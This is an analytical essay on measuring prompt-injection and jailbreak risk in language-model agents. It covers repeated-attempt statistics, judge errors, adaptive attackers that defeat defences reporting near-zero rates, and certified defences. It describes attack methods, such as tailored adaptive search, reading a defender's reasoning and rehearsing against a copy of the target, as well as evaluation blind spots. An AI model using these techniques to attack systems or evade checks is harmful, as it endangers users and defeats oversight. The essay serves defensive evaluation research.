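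Claude Opus 4.5 provides a test from November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model describes a benchmark in which Gray Swan selected attacks from a public competition that had worked against several models, and measured success after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. An equal chance of 4.7% on every try would give 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. The same formula overshoots for newer models and other tests:

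| Model and test | One try | Tries | Equal probabilities predict | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, Shade, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, Shade, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

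For Opus 4.5, the formula's error is small at ten attempts but large at a hundred, where it predicts that an attacker will almost always succeed. In practice, the attacker fails more than a third of the time.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern on five attacker goals, such as running a malicious script or sending phishing emails to the user's contacts. According to its *Technical Blog*, the average success rate against an agent running the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate with 25 attempts would have been practically 100%.

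Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the explanation on data from jailbreaking several models with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the probability that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests had tiny success probabilities and kept failing after many attempts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, for which every request eventually succeeded and the average had no such slow decline.

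A request with a success probability below one over the number of samples will usually show no successes. Testers can count the requests that show none, but they cannot tell whether such a request has a success probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model is a standard way to describe unequal scenarios. It assumes that each scenario's success probability comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given that probability, the attempts on the scenario are independent. The average success probability is α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), so small parameters mean very unequal scenarios. The chance that k tries on a random scenario all fail is

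β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is closer to 1 than the one before, because every failure makes it more likely that the scenario is strong. For large k, the product shrinks in proportion to 1/kᵅ. If α is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many tries leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken scenarios unbroken.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* tests the statistical model on 159 harmful requests, using three jailbreaking methods, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the statistical model predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, was off by 12 points. It tended to underestimate success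 because the formula gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts zero chance of ever succeeding.

The experiments also show that the better attack can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals in the request did worse than a trained attack model on the first try, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

In those experiments, between 72% and 100% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, so the fit had plenty of successes to use. Prompt injection tests of strong models produce few successes, and the beta shape may be wrong. A beta distribution that matches the Opus 4.5 figures for one and ten attempts predicts 85% after a hundred, which is closer than 99% to the actual 63% but still far too high. A cruder model fits all three figures almost exactly. If 63% of cases have a success probability of 7.5% per attempt and the rest have none,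 the attacker succeeds in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

Three numbers are too few to show that the two-group model is right, and the choice of model makes a large difference for larger numbers of tries. The two-group model stays at 63% after 1,000 tries, while a beta distribution that matches the figures for one and a hundred tries reaches about 84%.

The beta-binomial model also gives an upper limit for a clean test with clustered attempts. In the auto mode test, 72 scenarios faced ten attempts each and none succeeded. The limit on the average success probability then depends on ρ:

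| ρ | Effective number of attempts | Limit from the effective number | Beta-binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 0.07 | 442 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| 0.2 | 257 | 1.2% | 0.77% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The last two columns differ because the design effect describes variance, which depends on how many successes a weak scenario produces, whereas a clean result depends only on whether it produces any. Kaur therefore advises against putting the effective number into the Clopper–Pearson formula, and recommends reporting the ordinary limit on the raw counts beside a limit from a model of the clustering.

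Testers cannot estimate ρ without successes, so they cannot use the clean test to determine which row applies. They have to borrow a value from a similar test, such as the 0.07 from computer use, or accept the last row as a cautious limit.

### Successes that the judge misses

Suppose the judge recognises only a share s of the successful attacks, a share that statisticians call its sensitivity. An attempt then counts as a success with probability sp, so a clean test limits sp to 3/n and the real success probability to

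p ≤ 3/(sn)

The limit for independent attempts in the auto mode test would rise from 0.42% to 0.52% if the judge caught 80% of successes, and to 1.9% if it caught 22%.

The 22% figure comes from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), which studied a real AI agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the automatic check on its quality. In one batch of conversations, the check caught two of the nine recurring faults that human reviewers had found. In another, it flagged none of 100 conversations, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

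The language model doing the grading had often noticed the problems, and it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations. The pass-or-fail check ignored these notes and the model's scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An outsider who saw only the count of zero failures could not have known about the notes or how the check worked.

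Security tests can fail in similar ways. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* describes a test program that inserted the injection only if a free-text field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise, it ran the scenario without an attack and gave no warning, so a perfect score could mean that nobody had attacked the system. The program also stored only percentages, so the fault could not be discovered from its records. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it examined mainly judge success by matching strings or function calls. Such checks count an attack as failed if it reaches its goal by a route they don't cover.

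Requiring an attack to pass two judges makes false successes rarer and missed successes more common. If each judge independently caught 90% of the real successes, the two together would catch 81%. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack had to pass both a programmatic check of the action and a model's grading of the reply. The organisers based the model judge's pass mark, above 7 out of 10, on experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

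Asking one judge repeatedly helps little, because a judge that misunderstands a transcript will usually misunderstand it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times on one benchmark and found that the ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. For the most consistent model, doubling the ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

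Checking a sample by hand is better, but the choice of sample matters. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports human checks of two prompt-injection judges, which agreed with the reviewers 94% and 98% of the time. In every disagreement, the judge had recorded a success and the reviewers graded it a failure. The paper warns against concluding that the judges never miss a success. By the rule of three, if reviewers check 300 recorded failures and find no errors, up to 1% of all recorded failures could still be successes. In a test with a recorded success rate of 0.5%, that would be about twice the number of recorded successes.

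Measuring the judge's sensitivity directly, by giving it attacks known to have succeeded, takes far fewer checks. If it recognises 60 out of 60, its sensitivity is at least 95% with 95% confidence, and the upper limit on p rises by only about a twentieth. Running a deliberately weak model through the whole test would also reveal a program that fails to insert the injection. The sensitivity estimate holds only if the known successes resemble the ones the judge might miss, and the subtlest attacks are the least likely to be among them.

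### False alarms and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Judges also label failed attacks as successes. Suppose a judge does this for 0.1% of failures, and the true success probability is 10⁻⁵. A million attempts then produce about 10 real successes and 1,000 false ones, so the recorded success rate is about 100 times too high. If testers keep the records, people can read the 1,010 flagged transcripts and pick out the real successes. Finding missed successes among the other 999,000 would be much harder. Anthropic accepted some false positives in its browser test of Opus 4.5, where the grading model had "near-perfect recall".

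False alarms do more damage when a scenario counts as broken after one success in many tries. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a completely secure scenario has an 18% chance of at least one false success in 200 attempts. A test of 14 such scenarios would wrongly count two or three as broken on average. Random errors are unlikely to explain the Opus 5 computer-use result, because they would rarely produce 15 successes in a single scenario. A judge that consistently misgraded that scenario could, and reading the 15 transcripts would show whether this happened.

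When nobody can review every flagged attempt, the usual remedy is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let r be the recorded success rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, which is the share of real failures that the judge labels as failures. Recorded successes are a mixture of real and false ones, so r = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (r + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

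*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

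*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts the method to model judges. It estimates s and c from human-labeled examples, and its final interval accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates.

For very rare successes, the correction fails even when s and c are accurate. In the example with a million attempts, suppose the judge catches every success and testers know that its false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%. The formula gives the right answer on average, but its standard error is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the probability it estimates. If the real false-alarm rate is 0.11% but testers assume 0.1%, the estimate will be about 11 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the true probability.

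When the count is zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero if c is 1, whatever the sensitivity, and a negative estimate if c is lower. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with their 100 unflagged conversations, where the formula could not recover any of the 23 defects. The limit of 3/(sn) is still valid for a count of zero, provided the testers have measured s in some other way.

The formula also breaks down when the judge is little better than chance, because s + c is then close to 1 and the denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that this makes the correction unstable and can sharply widen its interval. It can happen even with judges that look accurate in ordinary use, because attacks change the text the judge reads. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with human labels on the output of jailbreaking attacks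 and found that, on average, the judges did no better than chance. Some of the apparent gains from trying many variations of an attack came from the judges' mistakes. Values of s and c from ordinary transcripts would not have revealed this, so testers need to measure them again on the output of the attacks they are testing.

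## Attackers who adapt to the defence

The bounds so far apply to attacks like those the testers ran. An adaptive attacker, who keeps changing the attack until it works, can find attacks that a random draw would almost never include. A defender facing such attackers needs to know the highest success probability a permitted attack can reach, which may be far above the average over a set of attacks.

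### Average and worst case

Suppose an attacker can send a system any nine-digit string. Exactly one of the billion possible strings succeeds, and it succeeds every time. A string drawn at random succeeds with probability 10⁻⁹, the average over all strings. The worst-case probability is 1, because an attacker who knows the right string always succeeds.

If one random string in a billion breaks a system, testers who try three million will see no successes 99.7% of the time, and will then report a 95% upper bound of one in a million. That bound is correct for random strings, but an informed attacker can break the system every time. A system with no working string would always pass the same test, so a clean result shifts the odds between the two systems by only 0.3%.

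An attacker guessing without hints would need about 500 million tries on average to find the string. If each response reveals how many leading digits are right, the attacker can work out the string one digit at a time, in at most 82 tries. Once the string is found, anyone who learns it can use it.

Attacks written by people or programs work much more often than random strings, but testing them still cannot rule out a stronger attacker. Any one attacker, meaning a particular person or program with a fixed budget of tries, has some probability of breaking a randomly chosen scenario. Testing that attacker on a sample of scenarios gives an upper bound on this probability in the usual way. The worst case is the highest such probability among all the attackers that the threat model permits. A lower bound for one attacker is also a lower bound for the worst case, but an upper bound for one attacker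 does not limit the worst case, because another attacker may do better. Tests can therefore show that a defence is weak against the best attacker, but they cannot show that it is strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides prompt injections into classes and notes that a system is only as robust as its survival rate against the class it handles worst. A test that omits this class overstates robustness, however hard the testers push the others. The paper cites Google's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which survived 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use a single kind of injection, the model survived in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same injections and done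 at least as well, but its search did not find them.

### Twelve defences with near-zero rates

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually after testing with a fixed set of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to the defence. Attacks tailored to each defence and run with plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

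Two of the defences use prompting to keep the model's attention on the user's request. They let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters that scan text for injections, and 71% of the time against the fourth. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the judge.

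More than 500 people took part in a competition to attack the defences. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the fixed attacks never succeeded, an automated adaptive attacker succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. A tester using only the fixed attacks would have reported a success rate of zero, and one using the automated attacker would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses.

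The rates for different defences are not comparable, because the tests followed each defence's original set-up. They also don't measure how much computing power the attacks needed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, so they set no tight limit on computing power and assumed an attacker who might know how the defence worked. This is the usual standard in computer security. They accept that a defence may rely on the computing power needed to break it, but not if a few days on rented processors would be enough.

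Some newer work adopts the standard. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. But fixed attacks are still used. *RAISED* (2026), on another trained defence, considers only attacks "chosen independently of the defended model", as do several common benchmarks.

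### Gemini 4 Argon and four attackers

By the autumn of 2026, the best models also did well against attacks that people had written for other models. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether this meant that the problem was solved.

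The evaluation has 100 scenarios. In each, a model uses software tools to carry out a user's request, and the attacker controls part of what one tool returns. The attacker wants the model to make a particular unrelated tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. Most of these calls are harmless, so the model cannot resist the attack just by recognising harmful actions. A program checks that the call and its details match the attacker's goal almost exactly. The attacker is a group of sixteen agents, all running the same model. Each agent can make up to 20 queries per scenario, for a maximum of 320.

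The table gives the share of scenarios that four attackers broke within the first 150 queries, against three of the models tested:

| Attacker | Against Gemini 3.6 Flash | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 66% | 13% |

If the team had stopped after three attackers, they could have reported that nothing worked against Gemini 4 Argon. With no successes in 100 scenarios, the 95% upper bound is 3%. Since none of the three attackers broke any of the 100 scenarios, this bound also covers the chance that at least one of them would break a new scenario of the same kind. The three results do not combine into a bound of 1%, because all three attackers faced the same scenarios.

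The 3% bound held when the team repeated the test under the same conditions, with the Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker breaking about 1% of scenarios. The bound failed when they changed one condition and let this attacker read the defending model's reasoning, which raised its success rate to 8%. With the reasoning hidden again, the strongest attacker broke 13%. If that attacker's true success probability were 3%, a result that high would occur about once in 100,000 tests, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The 3% bound was valid for the attackers originally tested, but not for a stronger one.

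The strongest attacker's success would also have been hard to predict from the results of the three weaker ones. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weaker three broke 24%, 23% and 27% of scenarios, and the fourth broke 66%. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models that are better at hacking in general are also better at prompt injection. On a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, Gemini 4 Argon scored 87%, while the other four attackers in that comparison scored between 22% and 54%. If Kurakin and colleagues are right, a bound measured against today's best attacker may be out of date when the next model appears, even if the defending system stays the same.

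With all 320 queries, Gemini 4 Argon broke 34% of the scenarios where it was also the defending model, which is more than one would expect from repetition alone. If every query in a scenario had the same chance of working, an attacker that broke 13% of scenarios within 150 queries would break at most 26% within 320, and fewer if some scenarios were harder than others. The extra eight scenarios could be luck, or the attacker may have learned from its failures and written better queries later on. Formulas that assume a fixed chance of success per query can underestimate an attacker that learns.

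This attacker broke 34 of 100 scenarios, so its success probability on similar scenarios is at least 25%, with 97.5% confidence by the Clopper–Pearson method. The worst-case success probability for 320 queries is therefore also at least 25%, but how much higher it might be is unknown.

These results are not a forecast for Google's products, because the team switched off all defences outside the model. A smaller experiment left those defences on. It used 80 scenarios with openly malicious goals from an older benchmark, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the defending model and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 as the attacker. Within 25 queries, the attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios, while the only adaptive attacker whose code the team could obtain and run succeeded in 2, so the result again depended on the attacker.

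### Testing on familiar attacks

A fixed set of attacks gives a misleading result when the developer used the same attacks to build the defence. The binomial model assumes that the tested attacks are a random draw from a larger pool and the system responds to them as it does to the rest of the pool.

Attacks used to build a defence cannot reliably show how often new attacks will succeed against it. A blocklist is the simplest example. Suppose 2% of the attacks in a huge pool work against a system. Testers draw 1,000 of them, 20 succeed, and the developer blocks those exact 20 strings. Rerunning the 1,000 attacks now gives no successes and an apparent upper bound of 0.3%, but new attacks from the pool still succeed almost 2% of the time. Training on the 20 successes may do more good than blocking them, because the model may learn to resist similar attacks. Checking whether it has requires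 a new draw from the pool, since the model may have learned to resist only the attacks it was trained on.

Developers can cause a milder form of the problem without any training if they try many versions of a defence on the same test and keep the one with the fewest successful attacks. The upper limit reported for that version can then be too low far more often than 5% of the time, as it can when red-teamers restart their count until they get a clean run.

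Training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model worse against others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, most of them variations on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite an example from Anthropic, where training a model to recognise injections in tool outputs made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had pasted. In both cases, a test on the kind of attack used in training could have shown an improvement.

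According to Nasr and colleagues, earlier research on image classifiers showed that training on a fixed set of attacks quickly fails against adaptive ones. Generating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training did give meaningful robustness, but only against the types of attack generated.

Attacks carried over from older models introduce a different bias. In the coding test of Claude Opus 5, the automated attacker Shade had practised against earlier models. Anthropic reports that 0.56% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. If Shade had practised on Opus 4.8, some of that improvement may reflect attacks that suit the older model better. Letting Shade practise on Opus 5 for as long would show how much. The auto mode test has the same weakness, because its attacks were tuned against Opus 4.7.

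Gray Swan's newer benchmark has biases in both directions. Its 1,130 attacks were selected because they worked well across several models in a competition, so they are stronger than a typical participant's attack. But a model released later is tested only with attacks developed against other models. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is not directly comparable because the model was one of the competition's targets. The system card also says that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

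Keeping the test material out of training removes one of these problems. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser assistant in 129 environments that it never uses for training. Professional red-teamers made ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, in 11 of the 129 environments. With auto mode on, none succeeded. The 95% upper bound on the share of similar environments in which these attacks would succeed within ten attempts is 2.3%. This bound is sound for professional red-teamers if the environments are representative, but a better attacker could exceed it, as happened with Gemini 4 Argon.

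### When sampling can bound the worst case

In the nine-digit example, sampling reveals little about the worst case because the working string stays the same while the attacker searches for it. Suppose instead that the system draws a new working string at random after the attacker commits to each attempt. Every string then has the same probability of success, 10⁻⁹, so the attacker can't improve the odds by choosing carefully. The average and worst-case probabilities are equal, so a bound on the average also applies to the worst case.

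Randomised smoothing applies a similar idea to image classifiers, which attackers can often fool with changes too small for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed version of any classifier. To label an image, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. The attacker can choose the image but cannot control the noise, which in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

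A small change to the image only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the classifier's answers to them cannot change much overall. If the classifier gives the most common label to at least a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For example, if 99% of the noisy copies get the label "dog" and σ is 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and no change smaller than 1.16 can alter the answer.

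The proof uses the worst case. Among all classifiers that label a share p of the noisy copies "dog", a given change to the image lowers that share the most when a flat boundary at right angles to the change separates dogs from everything else. If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards that boundary, the share labelled "dog" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee covers a neural network even if nobody understands how it works.

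Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on that label's share, at 99.9% confidence. If all 100,000 agree, the calculation is the same as for zero successes. The share of copies with a different label is at most 6.9/100,000, so p is at least 99.993% and R is about 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ needs about 220,000 copies that all agree, and 5σ needs about 24 million.

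For each image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that sampling error makes the certified radius too large. If the radius is correct, no attack within it, including any future attack, can change the smoothed classifier's answer. An attacker can still push an image close to a tie between classes, and the practical classifier, which uses a limited number of noisy copies of the image, may then decline to answer.

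But the guarantee covers only small changes. Within a radius of 1, an attacker could change a single pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the full range. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method correctly classified and certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that smoothing with ordinary Gaussian noise can certify only a ball around the original image, and that other researchers have proved limits on what smoothing can achieve.

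In a prompt injection, the attacker may write an entire email, so there is no harmless original that it has to resemble. Even a one-word edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

*SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts the idea to jailbreaks. The defence makes several copies of a user's prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority. The theorem for images has no equivalent for text, so the defence's guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small models. As more characters changed, the attack's success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero.

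They therefore replaced "always fails" with a probability. Once at least k characters have changed, the attack may still succeed with probability at most ε. In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and the defence changes 24 at random. They set k at 6 and ε at 5%, using data on one known attack against the model Llama 2. The chance of changing at least six of the attacker's characters is about 98%, so the attack fails on each copy with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. They recommend ten copies to reach a 95% chance of stopping the attack, but by their formula ten copies give more than 99.9%.

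This result depends heavily on ε. If a new attack survived half of such changes, the guaranteed chance of stopping it with ten copies would drop to about 60%. If it survived 80% of them, the guarantee would drop to 3%, because majority voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. The defender controls which characters change, but ε depends on the attack, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from existing attacks. They found that attacks that persuade through meaning survive character changes better than attacks that rely on an exact nonsense string. Their analysis also assumes the attacker cannot see the random changes or adapt to them while the defence is running. The certificate is useful against a known type of attack, but it does not bound the worst case over all prompts.

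### Unrealistically strong attackers

A developer could reply that the worst case is the wrong thing to measure because test attackers have advantages that real ones lack. Anthropic concedes that Shade has extra knowledge and tries. Test attackers also run no risk of getting caught, whereas any failed attempt may expose a real attacker. If a company detected 2% of failed attempts and blocked the sender each time, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of making 150 failed attempts without being caught.

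But an attacker can pay for access to a public model, build an assistant similar to the target's, practise on it, and send the real target only the finished attack. At the hackmyclaw challenge's cost of 8 cents per attempt, 320 queries would cost about $26, plus the cost of the attacking model. As Anthropic points out, one successful injection on a public web page can work against every AI agent that reads the page, so an attacker can spread the cost of the search over many victims.

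Attackers can sometimes succeed without knowing how the target is defended. MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, uses a hidden prompt to detect injections. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. But for Gemini 4 Argon, the success rate was 0% without access to the model's reasoning and 8% with it. A developer who keeps that reasoning hidden can fairly argue that the 8% does not apply.

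Damianakis and Psounis give their attacker similar advantages. They state that the resulting success rates do not estimate the risk in real use or set an upper bound on what other kinds of attacker could achieve. They chose this approach because weaker attacks no longer reveal much about the strongest models. A high success rate in such a test shows that a weakness exists, and finding it before an attacker does is valuable even if few attackers would find it.

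Estimating real harm also requires knowing who attacks and how often. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 malicious emails, and 990 of them are crude attempts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. The other ten come from someone who has practised on a copy of the system, and each has a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is about 1.1, and those ten emails account for 1.0 of it. If all 1,000 emails were crude, the expected number would be 0.1. Red-teamers can estimate the two success probabilities, but they need other evidence, such as records of real attacks, to estimate the number of skilled attackers.

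## Importance sampling and multilevel splitting

Under plain random sampling, about three million attempts must all fail to support an upper limit of one in a million on an attack's success probability. Measuring a probability of that size to within about 10% takes 100 million attempts. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can sometimes measure it with a few thousand samples. Analysts in finance, manufacturing and physics used such methods long before anyone tried them on language models.

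The savings require the tester to know the probabilities behind whatever is random in the test. For a language model's output, these probabilities are available because the model computes one for every possible token (a word or piece of a word) before sampling the next token. Most recent studies therefore fix the prompt, which could be an email containing an injection, and estimate how often the random choice of tokens leads to a harmful response. They call such a response a failure, which in a red-team test would be a successful attack.

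### Sampling from a worse model

Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers the prompt with the text x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability μ is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible texts. This sum has too many terms to add up one by one. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses.

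Plain sampling draws responses from p and counts the failures. Importance sampling draws them from another distribution q, called the proposal distribution, in which failures are more common. For a language model, the proposal can be a version of the same model that researchers have made likelier to fail. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(x) leaves its value unchanged:

μ = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] h(x)

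The second sum is the average value of [p(x)/q(x)] h(x) when x comes from q. So the tester draws N responses from the proposal, gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), counts every other response as zero, and takes the average:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

If the proposal makes a particular failure 1,000 times as likely as it is in the original model, each occurrence counts for a thousandth.

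If q(x) is above zero wherever p(x)h(x) is, this estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals μ. The proposal must therefore be able to produce every failure that the original model can. Otherwise, the second sum leaves some failures out, and the estimate is too low on average.

The ideal proposal is q(x) = p(x)h(x)/μ. It produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model, so every weight equals μ and a single sample gives the exact answer. But the formula contains μ, which the tester is trying to find. A tester could draw from this distribution by running the original model and keeping only the failures, but each failure would take 1/μ runs on average, and importance sampling is supposed to avoid needing that many.

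A good proposal can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose μ is 10⁻⁶ and the proposal fails 10% of the time, with the different failures in the same proportions as under the original distribution. Every failure then has weight 10⁻⁶/0.1, or 10⁻⁵. A test with 1,000 samples gives about 100 failures and an estimate of 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, which is 10⁻⁶. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million samples to get the roughly 100 failures required for the same precision.

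The right proportions are as important as the high failure rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error of the estimate into two parts:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's responses that are failures. χ² measures how far the proposal's mix of failures differs from the original model's mix, and it is zero when the two are the same. In the example, r is 0.1 and χ² is zero, so the squared relative error is 9/1,000 and the relative error is 9.5%. If the original model instead has two equally likely kinds of failure, and 99% of the proposal's failures are of the first kind, the proposal fails as often as before, but χ² is about 24 and the relative error rises to 50%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 25,000 samples.

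Importance weights are harder to control for long responses, because a response's weight is the product, over all its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the proposal's. If the original model gives each token a probability only 1% higher than the proposal does, a 1,000-token response has a weight of about 21,000, compared with 1 if the probabilities were equal.

### Failures the proposal almost never produces

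That formula uses the true relative error, which a tester has to estimate from the same samples, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In the example of the proposal with equal weights, the original model might also have a second kind of failure, nine times as likely as the first, which would make the true failure probability 10⁻⁵. The proposal makes the first kind common but produces the second kind only once in a million samples.

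In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears. The tester sees about 100 failures with equal weights, estimates μ at 10⁻⁶, and reports a 95% interval from about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is ten times too low, but the reported error is as small as when the estimate was right.

In the remaining 0.1% of tests, the second kind of failure appears once with a weight of 9, which adds 0.009 to the estimate and makes it about 900 times too high. The method is still unbiased because these rare overestimates exactly balance the underestimates, but that does not help someone who runs the test once. A plain test with no failures is less misleading, because its upper limit of 3/n allows for failures that the tester has not seen.

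The usual check on importance sampling is the effective sample size of the weights:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size differs from the effective number of attempts, which accounts for attempts that succeed or fail together. For 100 failures with equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one failure has a weight 100 times larger than each of the others, it falls to about 4, because that failure determines most of the estimate. The formula is only a rough guide. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) found that its derivation needs so many assumptions that the result is hard to consider even a reasonable approximation. Calculating the variance directly is usually harder than the original estimation problem, according to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021).

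A more serious weakness is that the effective sample size depends only on the weights in the sample. In the example, it has its highest possible value in every test except the rare one where the second kind of failure turns up, when it drops to about 1. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) describes the same problem in a related check. Its example is a distribution with two separate peaks, holding 80% and 20% of the probability. An approximation that fits one peak and ignores the other has constant weights, so it gets a perfect score.

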